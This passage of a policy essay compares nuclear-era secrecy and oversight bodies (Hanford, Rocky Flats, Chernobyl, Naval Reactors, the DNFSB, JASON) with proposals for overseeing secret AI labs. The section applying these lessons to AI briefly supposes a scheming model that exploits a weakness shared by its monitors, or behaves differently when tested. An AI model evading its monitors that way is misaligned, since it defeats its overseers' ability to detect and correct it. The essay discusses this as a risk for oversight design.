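Nuclear secrecy hid dangers from Congress and from the people exposed to them. Critics of lockdown often cite this record, but secrecy contributed to the harm only in some cases. In others it just delayed the harm's discovery or made little difference.

### The Hanford releases

After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American weapons plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *History* recounts how Congress in 1954 also made the AEC responsible for promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics called this a conflict of interest. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that split the AEC in two (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC took over safety regulation, but only for civilian activities. The weapons plants went to the other successor, which became part of the Department of Energy in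 1977, so the organisation that needed their output was still responsible for their safety.

On 3 December 1949 the AEC deliberately released radioactive gas from its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, because the Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from a distance. Hanford normally let used fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, but for this "Green Run" staff dissolved it after 16 days. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter was left, about 600 times as much as after 90 days. Staff also switched off the scrubbers, which normally removed an estimated 90% of the iodine from the exhaust. Roughly 8,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) went up the chimney, and the weather kept much of it close to the ground nearby. Some readings on vegetation were 400 times the limit then thought safe for livestock over the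 long term.

The Green Run remained classified until 1986. The fullest inquiry into it came from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a federal panel that reported in 1995. The committee thought the effects on public health were quite limited. It accepted that the AEC had good reason to hide the purpose of the release from the Soviet Union, but distinguished this from hiding the existence of a risk. With a warning, residents could have stayed indoors or changed what they ate. The committee could not say whether the AEC could have warned them without revealing the purpose.

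Outside reviewers might not have stopped the release, because in 1949 nobody knew that people would take in most of the iodine by drinking milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. Jack Healy, who gave the go-ahead that night, later said that Hanford's manager would have objected strongly if he had known about the milk. Secrecy left residents no chance to take precautions and hid the release for 37 years, but it does not explain why the planners misjudged the risk.

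Hanford's routine work released far more iodine, nearly 685,000 curies between 1944 and 1947. Here secrecy hindered safety more directly. During the war, General Groves refused a practice evacuation proposed by the contractor, Du Pont, because it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project".

In 1954 Hanford's manager warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing because of contamination. Officials worried about the public reaction, and also that a rival could use the contamination data to work out how much plutonium the site was making. The data did contain that secret, which suggests that a lab may not always be able to publish its safety evidence while guarding its methods. But Hanford could have warned people about the fish without giving any figures, and it released neither figures nor a warning until many years later.

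### Secrets kept to avoid embarrassment

During the 1940s, doctors working for the bomb project injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it. In December 1946 a medical officer recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients. An AEC official overruled the recommendation in February 1947 out of concern, ACHRE found, that the government had laid itself open to "a devastating lawsuit". That July, a declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory reported that its biology and health directors thought releasing the reports would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still refused. The main report on the injections was the basis for widely used plutonium safety rules, yet the public could not get it until 1971.

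The AEC's ethical rules made this worse. In 1947 it began to require that patients consent to experiments and have some hope of benefiting from them. It would declassify older secret experiments only if they had met those conditions, so those that had failed to meet them stayed secret. Mark Goodman, who studied radiation releases for the committee, adds that the AEC's insurance branch later took on a formal role in deciding what to declassify. The injections in the disputed report took place before the 1947 decision, which hid them from the public and made it harder to hold the doctors to account.

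ACHRE found that after about 1950 the government typically did not classify research on human subjects, even when it had military purposes. It also found that officials publicly claimed to keep secrets only for national security, but privately cited public relations and legal liability. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgement that the physical harm from the radiation was probably less than the damage done by the initial secrecy and the later failures to be honest about it. An agency that could classify an AI lab's safety results would also be tempted to use secrecy to avoid embarrassment and liability, most of all for the worst results.

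Outside experts can raise safety concerns inside a secret programme, as another set of tests shows. Between 1949 and 1952 the Army's Chemical Corps spread about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, to develop weapons that would contaminate land. It appointed a panel of outside experts to check that the tests were safe. The chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was enthusiastic about the weapons, but he objected to using tantalum because it stays radioactive for months, and other members pressed the Army about radioactive dust. ACHRE thought the panel as a whole had handled the health questions responsibly.

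The panel had much less influence over secrecy. One member feared that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would stumble on the site, and Hamilton proposed announcing the tests in a low-key way, but officials refused. Goodman found no sign of a national security motive and concluded that officials mainly wanted to avoid public alarm.

### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons from 1952. Workers found drums leaking radioactive waste into an open field in 1959, but the plant did not admit the leak until 1970, after wind had spread contaminated soil across the Denver area, according to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*. According to EBSCO's account of the site, officials often refused public requests for information about hazards, claiming the records were classified.

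On 6 June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the plant, after what the Los Angeles Times (1989) described as a two-year joint investigation. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) then heard evidence for two and a half years. It found that from 1985 the Department of Energy had refused virtually every request by the EPA and Colorado's health department to inspect the plant, citing "national security" or a lack of jurisdiction. In 1987 the department applied for a permit to burn hazardous waste in a new incinerator but would not let the EPA inspect the incinerator to check the application.

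Secrecy was only one of the obstacles. The investigation began with evidence of crimes already in the state health department's files, and the grand jury called both regulators lax. Of about 55 department employees at the plant in 1985, two worked on the environment and safety, both part-time. The easiest way for the contractor, Rockwell International, to earn bonuses worth millions of dollars was to meet production goals and neglect environmental law. The grand jury did not hear a full defence case, and prosecutors did not bring the indictments it wanted against eight people. But Calhoun's *Wake-up Call* recounts that Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in March 1992 and agreed to pay $18.5 million.

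The violations came mainly from the incentives and from regulators' reluctance to confront another government agency. The department used secrecy as an excuse to keep inspectors out, which helped the violations continue. The grand jury did not try to establish whether the violations endangered anyone's health.

### The flaw in the Soviet reactor

The Soviet Union's RBMK reactors had a fault in their emergency shutdown. Operators stopped the reactor by lowering control rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. Rods took about 18 seconds to insert fully. As a rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the reactor could speed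 up before the absorbing part arrived.

On 26 April 1986, operators running a test on Unit 4 at Chernobyl had raised nearly all the control rods, and the reactor was already unstable. Lowering the rods probably made the final power surge much worse, although nobody knows for certain what started it.

Engineers had measured this effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4 itself. The history is in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, by an expert group that advised the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chief designer wrote to the other RBMK plants about the problem and promised changes, but did not make them, and nobody imposed the proposed limit on how many rods operators could fully raise. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

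The operators at Chernobyl knew they had to keep a minimum number of rods in the reactor, but they thought this was for balancing the power, and no instrument in the control room displayed the number conveniently. They also knew little about an accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975. A government commission understood that the reactor's design was to blame, but the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. According to a later Soviet inquiry, whose report the IAEA reprinted, nobody told the people in charge of operating RBMK plants the real causes.

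INSAG-7 attributes these failures to poor communication between organisations, weak regulation and a general lack of "safety culture", and does not single out classification. Secrecy contributed to the disaster by hiding the lessons of Leningrad. It was less of a factor after the 1983 discovery, because the designer had told the plants about the flaw and the people who knew of it failed to act.

After the accident, outsiders found the flaw quickly. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators almost entirely and did not mention the rods, and the IAEA's advisers accepted their account as plausible. But the Soviet delegation had also supplied data on rod positions and power distribution. Some analysts who simulated the accident with this data could not reproduce such a fast surge, so they looked for an additional cause. Western analysts appear to have been the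 first to publicly propose the rod effect, which Soviet experts acknowledged in 1987. INSAG-7 moved much of the blame to the design, but still called critical actions by the operators "most ill judged".

INSAG-7 also concluded that an independent review before the accident would surely have found the design faults. This is probably right, since the reactor broke many of the Soviet Union's own safety rules. But the Western analysts had a destroyed reactor to explain, which is easier than finding a fault that nobody suspects. The Soviet engineers had found the faults themselves, but no one independent had the power to insist on a repair.

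### Two calculations by small secret teams

During the Second World War, a few physicists in the American bomb project had to work out whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere by making the nitrogen in the air fuse. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not, and a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in 1946. The reaction can spread only if very hot air gains more energy from fusion than it loses as radiation. Even under extreme assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses, the losses were at least about 1.6 times the gains. Every later nuclear test has been consistent with this conclusion.

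The United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 in a test named Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and exposed islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation.

Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives a version of the usual explanation, that the scientists underestimated how much the lithium fuel would add to the explosion. Most accounts blame one form of lithium, lithium-7. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject this because modern simulations at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 contributed little. A colleague at Livermore, the other American weapons design lab, independently got similar results. Bates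 and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere in the calculations, perhaps in how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

No one can therefore say whether outsiders would have caught the error. Even if lithium-7 had been the cause, openness would have helped little. The first journal paper to report the relevant reaction appeared on the day of the test. Its estimate covered only one part of the reaction and was about a seventh of the modern value for the whole. Physicists without the classified design could not have predicted the yield. A separate team with clearances might have done better, but it would also have worked in secret.

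Outsiders could still have asked what would happen to the people nearby if the forecast was wrong by a factor of two, which requires no knowledge of the bomb's design. The Bravo designers also had less room for error than Bethe's team, because they needed an accurate figure from crude simulations, while Bethe's team had only to show that losses exceeded gains under pessimistic assumptions. A claim that an AI model is too weak to cause a catastrophe can leave a margin for error, as the atmosphere calculation did. It is harder to build such a margin into a claim that training gave the model the intended aims.

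### Cleared reviewers and a secret cipher

The National Security Agency's Skipjack cipher is the closest of these cases to an outside evaluation of a secret AI model. In April 1993 the White House announced an encryption system for phone calls and data that would let police with legal authority decode messages. The system used Skipjack, which was classified, and critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the cipher. The government invited 11 outside experts to examine it, and six declined. Reviewers had to obtain security clearances and publish their findings without revealing the design.

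The other five met for three days in June and three in July, and published their conclusions on 28 July in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). They found no significant risk that anyone could break the cipher by a shortcut. They also estimated how long it would resist an attacker who tried every key. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so there were about 17 million times as many. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much after 24 halvings, or 36 years, as breaking DES did in 1993.

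The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many years of labour, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher, and added some tests of their own. They concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy. The government kept the cipher classified to protect the agency's design techniques and to stop others from building compatible devices that the police could not decode.

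Brickell and colleagues, who had clearance, left the rest of the encryption system for a later report. In 1994, before they had assessed it, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a serious flaw in it by experimenting with a prototype device, without seeing the classified design. Users could forge the data that gave the police access, because the check protecting it had only 65,536 possible values and a computer could try them until one worked.

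The National Security Agency declassified its Skipjack cipher in June 1998. The cryptographers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon published an attack that was slightly faster than trying every key, but it worked only on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling. Brickell and colleagues had tested Skipjack against differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small changes to a message alter the encrypted result. The 1998 attack used a new variant that looks for changes that can never occur, and other cryptographers later used it against many other ciphers.

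Supporters of lockdown can point out that five reviewers with clearances reached the right conclusion in about five weeks without revealing anything they had promised to protect. Critics can reply that open analysis showed how narrow the safety margin was and produced a method the reviewers did not have. Skipjack was also easier to review than a frontier model, because it behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, and the reviewers could draw on decades of work on breaking ciphers, including the agency's own long effort to break Skipjack.

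## Classified programmes that built independent safety checks

The Skipjack reviewers worked for a few weeks and then disbanded. Classified checks on American nuclear programmes have continued for decades, with mixed results. The bodies that carry them out differ most in what they can do when they find a problem.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may see | What it may publish | Can it stop work? |
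|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | The Energy and Navy secretaries choose the director, with the president's approval | Everything about the Navy's reactors | Yearly safety and environmental reports, but no designs | Yes |
| Rival weapons laboratories | The contractors that run them choose the directors | Each other's warhead designs | Almost nothing; yearly letters go to the president and Congress | No |
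| Sandia's safety engineers | Their laboratory | Warhead designs | Almost nothing at the time | No |
| Drell panel (1990) | A committee of the House of Representatives | Classified warhead designs | An unclassified report | No |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The president, with the Senate's consent | By law, whatever it considers necessary at the weapons plants | Recommendations and letters, without protected information | No |
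| JASON | Its own members | What the agency paying for a study provides | What that agency releases | No |

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is the office responsible for the nuclear power plants of American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. When he retired, President Reagan signed an executive order to preserve how it worked. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) puts one director in charge of both the Navy's and the Energy Department's parts of the programme for an eight-year term, which the two secretaries can end early only if they agree. The director writes and enforces the safety standards and has direct access to both secretaries. Congress later gave the order the force of law, and under the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) it stays in force until the law changes.

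The office keeps representatives at its laboratories and shipyards who can halt unsafe work. If one of them shuts down a training reactor, only the director can allow it to restart. When NASA (2003) studied the office for ideas for human space flight, it found that critical decisions needed the agreement of every technical manager concerned. If nobody objected to a proposal, managers had to look for counterarguments. The design laboratories received a fixed fee, so they earned no more by rushing, whereas the contractor at Rocky Flats received production bonuses.

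But Naval Reactors both designs and regulates reactors, the same conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. NASA found that the office had no separate safety department, because it made safety part of everyone's job. Outside review partly makes up for this. By long-standing practice, the office submits new reactor designs in confidence to the NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. They can criticise a design but cannot block it, since naval reactors need no NRC licence. Committee members also visit ships. The NRC (2012) wrote to thank the programme's director after officers of the carrier *Harry S. Truman* briefed members on its reactor plant and the problems it might face.

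By the end of 2024 the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) was running 97 reactors and had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years of operation. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2015) said that it had never had a nuclear accident, and none has come to light since. When something has not happened in *n* years of operation, statisticians take 3/*n* as the highest yearly rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence. For naval reactors, this upper limit is about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, or one every 26 years for a fleet of 97. The record is excellent, but it cannot show by itself that the risk is negligible.

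The phrase "nuclear accident" also leaves out some disasters. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a leak in its pipes caused the reactor to shut down, leaving the boat without the power to surface.

The programme publishes yearly reports, but it writes them itself. Mueller, Gang and Petit prepared the latest one on worker safety, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026), and the director approved it. Foreign governments provide a separate check on radiation. The ships visit ports in more than 50 countries, and Japan, for one, takes its own measurements. A serious release would probably close many of those ports to the Navy, which gives the programme a strong reason to prevent one. Individual officers can also lose their posts. In 2007 the Navy removed the captain of the submarine *Hampton* from command after finding that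 sailors had skipped checks of the reactor's water and faked the records.

### Rival laboratories and one chance in a million

Two laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design the nuclear parts of American warheads. They competed for work throughout the Cold War. Each has its own physicists and computer codes, and a motive for finding fault with the other. Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, it has relied more on this rivalry, with each laboratory assessing warheads that the other designed.

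The directors of the two laboratories, and of Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts, also write to the secretaries of energy and defence every year about whether the warheads are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume testing. A director cannot withdraw a warhead from service, but a 2002 law requires the secretaries to pass the directors' letters to the president unaltered, and the president to send them to Congress.

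A numerical standard gave Sandia's engineers a firmer basis for their arguments. In March 1968, two months after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland, Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons, set limits on the risk of accidental detonation. The chance of a nuclear explosion had to be below one in a million in a crash or fire, and below one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling.

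Sandia could not test a one-in-a-million failure rate directly, so it based its safety case on the weapon's parts. Engineers sealed the firing circuits behind a barrier with two separate switches, called strong links, each of which closes only on a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. They also added weak links, parts that fail early in a fire and disable the weapon before the heat can defeat the switches. If each switch has a one in a thousand chance of failing in an accident, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million.

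The hard part was getting the devices into existing weapons. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, warned the Atomic Energy Commission that older weapons did not meet the limits and recommended refitting or retiring them. The first bomb with the complete set of devices entered service in 1977. But refits competed with new weapons for money, and some officers worried that extra safety devices would make weapons less reliable. In 1990, 16 years after Fowler's warning, the Air Force still had missiles without the new devices on alert bombers. Sandia's engineers were competent, had full access to the designs and could point to an official limit, but they had no authority over the weapons and could not take the dispute to the public.

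### The Drell panel

In the spring of 1990 the *Washington Post* reported the laboratories' worries about several warheads, and the laboratories' directors testified about them to the Senate. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off the alert bombers. The House Armed Services Committee then appointed three physicists with clearances to review the safety of all American warheads: Sidney Drell of Stanford, John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser.

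Their public report came out that December. By then, three-dimensional computer simulations of accidents had shown that designers had underestimated the risk from some warheads. The panel wanted modern electrical safety devices in every weapon and urged the use of a type of explosive that is very unlikely to detonate in a crash or fire. It was particularly concerned about the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles, because the missile's rocket fuel sits close to the warhead's ordinary explosive.

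Most of the weapons that worried the panel soon left service. This was probably due more to the end of the Cold War than to the report, since President George H. W. Bush took all bombers off alert in September 1991 and retired thousands of shorter-range weapons. The Navy kept the W88 and has never changed it to the safer type of explosive. Still, three people with clearances had given Congress a judgement independent of the weapons' designers and owners, and had made much of it public.

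### A board that can only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, as contamination at Rocky Flats and other weapons plants was becoming public. The founding law, as set out by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2020), requires all five members to be civilian experts in nuclear safety. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may have significant financial ties to the Energy Department or its contractors. The Board can issue subpoenas and station inspectors at the plants. The Energy Secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary, and may refuse only people who lack a clearance or do not need the information for their duties.

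The Board cannot give orders or delay the construction of a plant, and it does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves. Its main power is to require the Energy Secretary to respond to its recommendations. It publishes them for comment, and the secretary must accept or reject each one in writing. Under the U.S. Code (2023), the secretary then publishes the final decision with reasons, sends it to Congress, and has 90 days to produce a plan for carrying out any recommendations accepted.

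In 1994, for example, the Board recommended that the department make safe the plutonium and other nuclear materials left in deteriorating storage when production stopped. The department accepted the recommendation and spent years on the work. A rejected recommendation can also have some effect. After the department turned down one in 2019 about a plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, the Board required yearly reports on safety improvements there.

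For most of three decades, the Department of Energy gave the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board what it asked for. In July 2025 the Board told Congress that it had no refusals to report for the previous six months (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025). A year later it listed eight, and called its problems with access the most significant in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the department's weapons programme, had shut the Board's staff out of a regular call about safety across its sites. It had also redacted reports from Nevada and refused to hand over the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. In March it had stopped supporting a review of electrical testers at Pantex, so the Board could not check equipment that protects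 nuclear explosives from stray current.

Officials said that some of the material was preliminary or concerned facilities outside the Board's remit. In a memorandum of 10 March, the department claimed that the Energy Secretary could refuse access on those grounds. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied in April that the law lets the Board decide what it needs. Some of the work in Nevada probably falls outside the remit, but if the department decides which parts, the Board cannot tell what it is missing. The dispute was still unresolved in late November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported on it in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

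The Board also lacks a quorum. It needs three members and has had only one, Patricia Lee, since October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the Board would lose the ability to issue formal recommendations, which the Energy Secretary must answer. Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) faults the White House for not nominating enough members. Lee's term ends in October 2027. A president who wants less oversight can therefore disable the Board by leaving its seats empty, without repealing any law.

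### JASON and the age of plutonium

JASON is a group of academic scientists, many of them physicists, who hold clearances and study technical questions, mostly during the summer. It has advised the Pentagon and other agencies since 1959 (Wright 2019, *NNSA Decision to Renew Jason Science Advisors Contract is the Right Call*). The agencies are not required to act on its findings.

Some of JASON's most influential work concerns pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Officials have argued that the country must make new ones partly because the old plutonium may deteriorate. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) recounts JASON's 2006 finding that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. But in a two-page assessment in 2019, JASON urged the government to resume production "expeditiously", and this became part of the case for making 80 pits a year.

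Congress ordered a full study, which JASON finished in March 2026. The study concluded that the pits were aging slowly and that the changes did not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. It still advised the government to build the capacity to make new pits in case problems appear later. The National Nuclear Security Administration released the unclassified summary on 7 August and withheld the rest. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the agency had first tried to withhold the summary as well. The group campaigns against making new pits, so it has an interest in emphasising this.

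JASON's position became more awkward in 2019, when the Pentagon ended its contract and the National Nuclear Security Administration took it over. The agency now pays for studies that may undermine its own plans. The 2026 summary did not reach the conclusion most useful to the agency, so JASON has evidently not become compliant. But the agency can still decide how much of JASON's reasoning other people can read.

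### What the working checks had in common

Overseers needed technical competence to use their other powers well. The Drell panel could question warhead designs because its members understood them, and Naval Reactors trains its headquarters staff to know a design as well as the contractor does. Competence alone is not enough, though, because Congress's former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also had an expert staff but was still not an effective check.

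Checkers also needed a line of authority independent of the people under pressure to move quickly. The director of Naval Reactors has this independence within the government through a long term and direct access to two secretaries, and the Drell panel had it because Congress appointed it. Sandia's engineers lacked it, and their warnings took 16 years to take full effect.

Requiring officials to answer in public mattered most where safety reviewers could not stop work. The Energy Secretary could reject the Board's advice, but had to sign the rejection and give reasons that opponents could quote. Naval Reactors shows that a body with the power to stop work can do well with little public debate, though few organisations have kept such high standards for so long without public debate.

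It also helped when accidents hurt the people running the programme. A submarine's crew lives beside its reactor, and a captain can lose a command over false records. At Hanford, by contrast, much of the harm fell on neighbours who did not know about it.

These lessons come from a handful of American programmes, and most of the bodies attract attention because they lasted. Although the Board had competence, legal independence and a public procedure, it lost much of its effect once the department stopped cooperating and the White House left Board seats empty. Legal powers depend on someone outside the agency, usually in Congress, who is willing to enforce them.

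### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Kokotajlo's contrast between AI and rockets also applies to reactors, because Rickover's engineers could calculate how a reactor would respond to a pump failure and then check the answer on a prototype. A regulator could require AI labs to keep the chance of catastrophic misalignment below one in a million, but no lab could show that it had met the limit.

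Sandia's method of combining parts also depends on the failures being independent. Suppose a single cause defeats both switches in one accident out of 10,000 (an invented figure). The chance of a nuclear explosion is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, however good each switch is. Engineers can search for shared causes such as heat, crushing or lightning, because a warhead's faults aren't deliberately hidden and lightning isn't aimed at the weakest point. A scheming model, however, might look for a weakness that all its monitors share, and one may well exist if the lab built the monitors from similar models.

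The nuclear checkers also had a subject that changed slowly. JASON could return to the same metal after 20 years and build on its earlier findings, while frontier labs replace their models within months. At the end of 2018, OpenAI's newest published language model was the first GPT. A director of AI safety appointed then for eight years, the term used at Naval Reactors, would have had to relearn much of the subject several times before leaving.

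Most of these bodies did their best-known work after the arms race had slowed. The worst abuses at the weapons plants happened under pressure to produce, and Congress created the Safety Board as the Cold War was ending. In 2026 the Energy Department is trying to raise production again while refusing the Board's requests. The Board has pointed out that the two coincide, but that doesn't prove the push for production caused the refusals.

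Naval Reactors is the best counterexample, because it kept its authority throughout a race with the Soviet navy. Soviet submarines had several fatal reactor accidents in those years, including one on the *K-19* in 1961. Both navies worked in secret, so secrecy alone cannot explain the difference in their safety records. But the American programme began with strict standards and a powerful director, whereas anyone trying to impose the same arrangement on AI labs now would have to do so mid-race.

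In other ways, AI is easier to check than nuclear weapons. Testers can run the same trial on a model thousands of times, while the United States has not exploded a warhead since 1992. Rival companies can also examine each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 with models they had already released. But the companies can stop whenever they choose, whereas the government can order the weapons laboratories to review each other because it owns them.

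Much of a lab's safety also depends on ordinary procedures that nuclear inspectors would recognise. An inspector with the access the Safety Board is legally entitled to might have caught the configuration error that let Anthropic's models onto the internet, or the missing safeguards in OpenAI's Hugging Face test, without knowing anything about the models' aims.

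## A government-run project that houses safety research

The nuclear inspectors had an advantage over anyone who examines a frontier lab today, because the government owned the plants. Some supporters of lockdown want a similar arrangement for AI. The state would direct the most advanced development, probably in classified facilities, and safety researchers would work inside. Supporters say these researchers could examine the project's models more thoroughly than outsiders can examine a private lab's.

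### The case for bringing the labs together

Competition limits how long a lab can pause to investigate a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading American lab is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and ten months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If it pauses for three months after a worrying test, its American rival overtakes it. If the two American labs had merged into one government project, the project could pause for three months and still be seven months ahead of the Chinese lab. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests the West may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety in this way, and says private labs would have to coordinate to do it.

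A state project could also give its own cleared safety researchers AL3 access or better, including the weights, training records and raw test results, whereas METR sees what a lab agrees to show it. The project's directors could order every team to share its safety methods, and could set a single threshold for halting a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that competition undermines the thresholds labs set for themselves. Anthropic's policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was outpacing it.

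Supporters add that the government knows too little about what the labs are doing. Harris and Harris of the company Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), and one former researcher told them that labs were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Harris and Harris also argue that companies have little commercial reason to study how to control systems much smarter than people, so the government would have to fund much of that work.

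A government-run project could clear hundreds of safety researchers, which would be a good answer to Kokotajlo's complaint about the number of researchers. It would do less to address his complaint about motives, because the project would still choose the researchers, pay them and decide who else learned of their findings.

### Four versions of the project

The proposals differ mainly in how much they value safety research for its own sake. The economist Samuel Hammond made such research the priority in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). His project would compel the leading companies to work together on safety and sort AI research into three tiers, like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Companies could continue low-risk work freely. For medium-risk work, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept safety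 tests and outside audits, and keep their weights private. High-risk training could take place only in secure government data centres cut off from outside networks.

Hammond also wanted sites where academics could study the internals of large models. To learn about dangers early, the government would build models too expensive or too dangerous for companies to develop, including some trained to misbehave. This could speed up AI development, and Hammond acknowledged that it might produce a superintelligence by accident, but he preferred to run that risk under controlled conditions.

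Aschenbrenner's version is closer to a defence contract. He predicted that the labs would merge more or less voluntarily, that Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Safety is one of his reasons for wanting the government in charge. He thinks regulators would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week, and he does not trust startups to make decisions about safety.

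He is not confident that the government would make them well either. He recalls that the committee the government set up in 1939 to study uranium gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and that for months in 1941 American officials ignored a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. His main claim is that the government will take over, whether or not this is a good idea.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It recommended two specific measures, long-term contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies, neither of which concerns safety research.

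Harris and Harris try to combine racing with caution. They want the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to approve major training runs jointly. At least one full-time expert on the risk of losing control of AI would report directly to the project's leadership and have some authority over development. The project would also reserve computing power and staff for control research. The whistleblower protection they recommend for this work covers researchers who take dissenting assessments to the project's leaders, but not those who take them to Congress.

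### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous. The text sets out three priorities, though the abstract mentions four: keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep the option of abandoning rapid development, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. The paper also lists seven more specific safety features.

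| Safety feature | How it would work | Effect on outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Teams report at regular intervals, when they scale up training by a set amount, and when a model shows a listed capability; staff can formally dissent | Replaces it: reports go to the project's leaders and internal checkers |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can briefly halt a training run; teams must present a safety case before each major step | Replaces it |
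| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, approve or block those steps | Replaces it, but the experts could come from independent groups |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors examine how the project manages risk; a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Restores a little: some audit findings could become public |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rival countries and plan for crises such as stolen weights or a coup inside the project | Neither |
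| Designated verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Restores a little: lighter clearances and foreign partners, but no need for access to the models |
| Automated research plan | The Board approves limits on what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work | Replaces it |

None of these features would let an uncleared researcher examine one of the project's models. The public would be most likely to learn something about the models' safety from the audit. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could oversee it, and the law requires the Secretary of Defense to send that office's findings to Congress twice a year. The findings become public within 60 days, apart from material that would threaten national security. But officials would decide what to remove, and the president can dismiss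 inspectors general.

The internal checks would be stronger than most of those in the nuclear programmes. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. The project's Board could also block work, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot do. If Congress made the Board's approval a condition of training, a president who left the Board's seats empty would stop the project instead of freeing it from oversight.

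Hastings-Woodhouse suggests METR and Redwood Research, among other groups, as sources of expertise for the Board. This would let capable critics see everything, but it would also remove them from the small group of outsiders able to challenge the project in public. The plan for an emergency pause recommends that the United States tell China about the pause and, ideally, provide verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability, so Chinese officials might see evidence that American academics had never seen.

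### Researchers who could not get in

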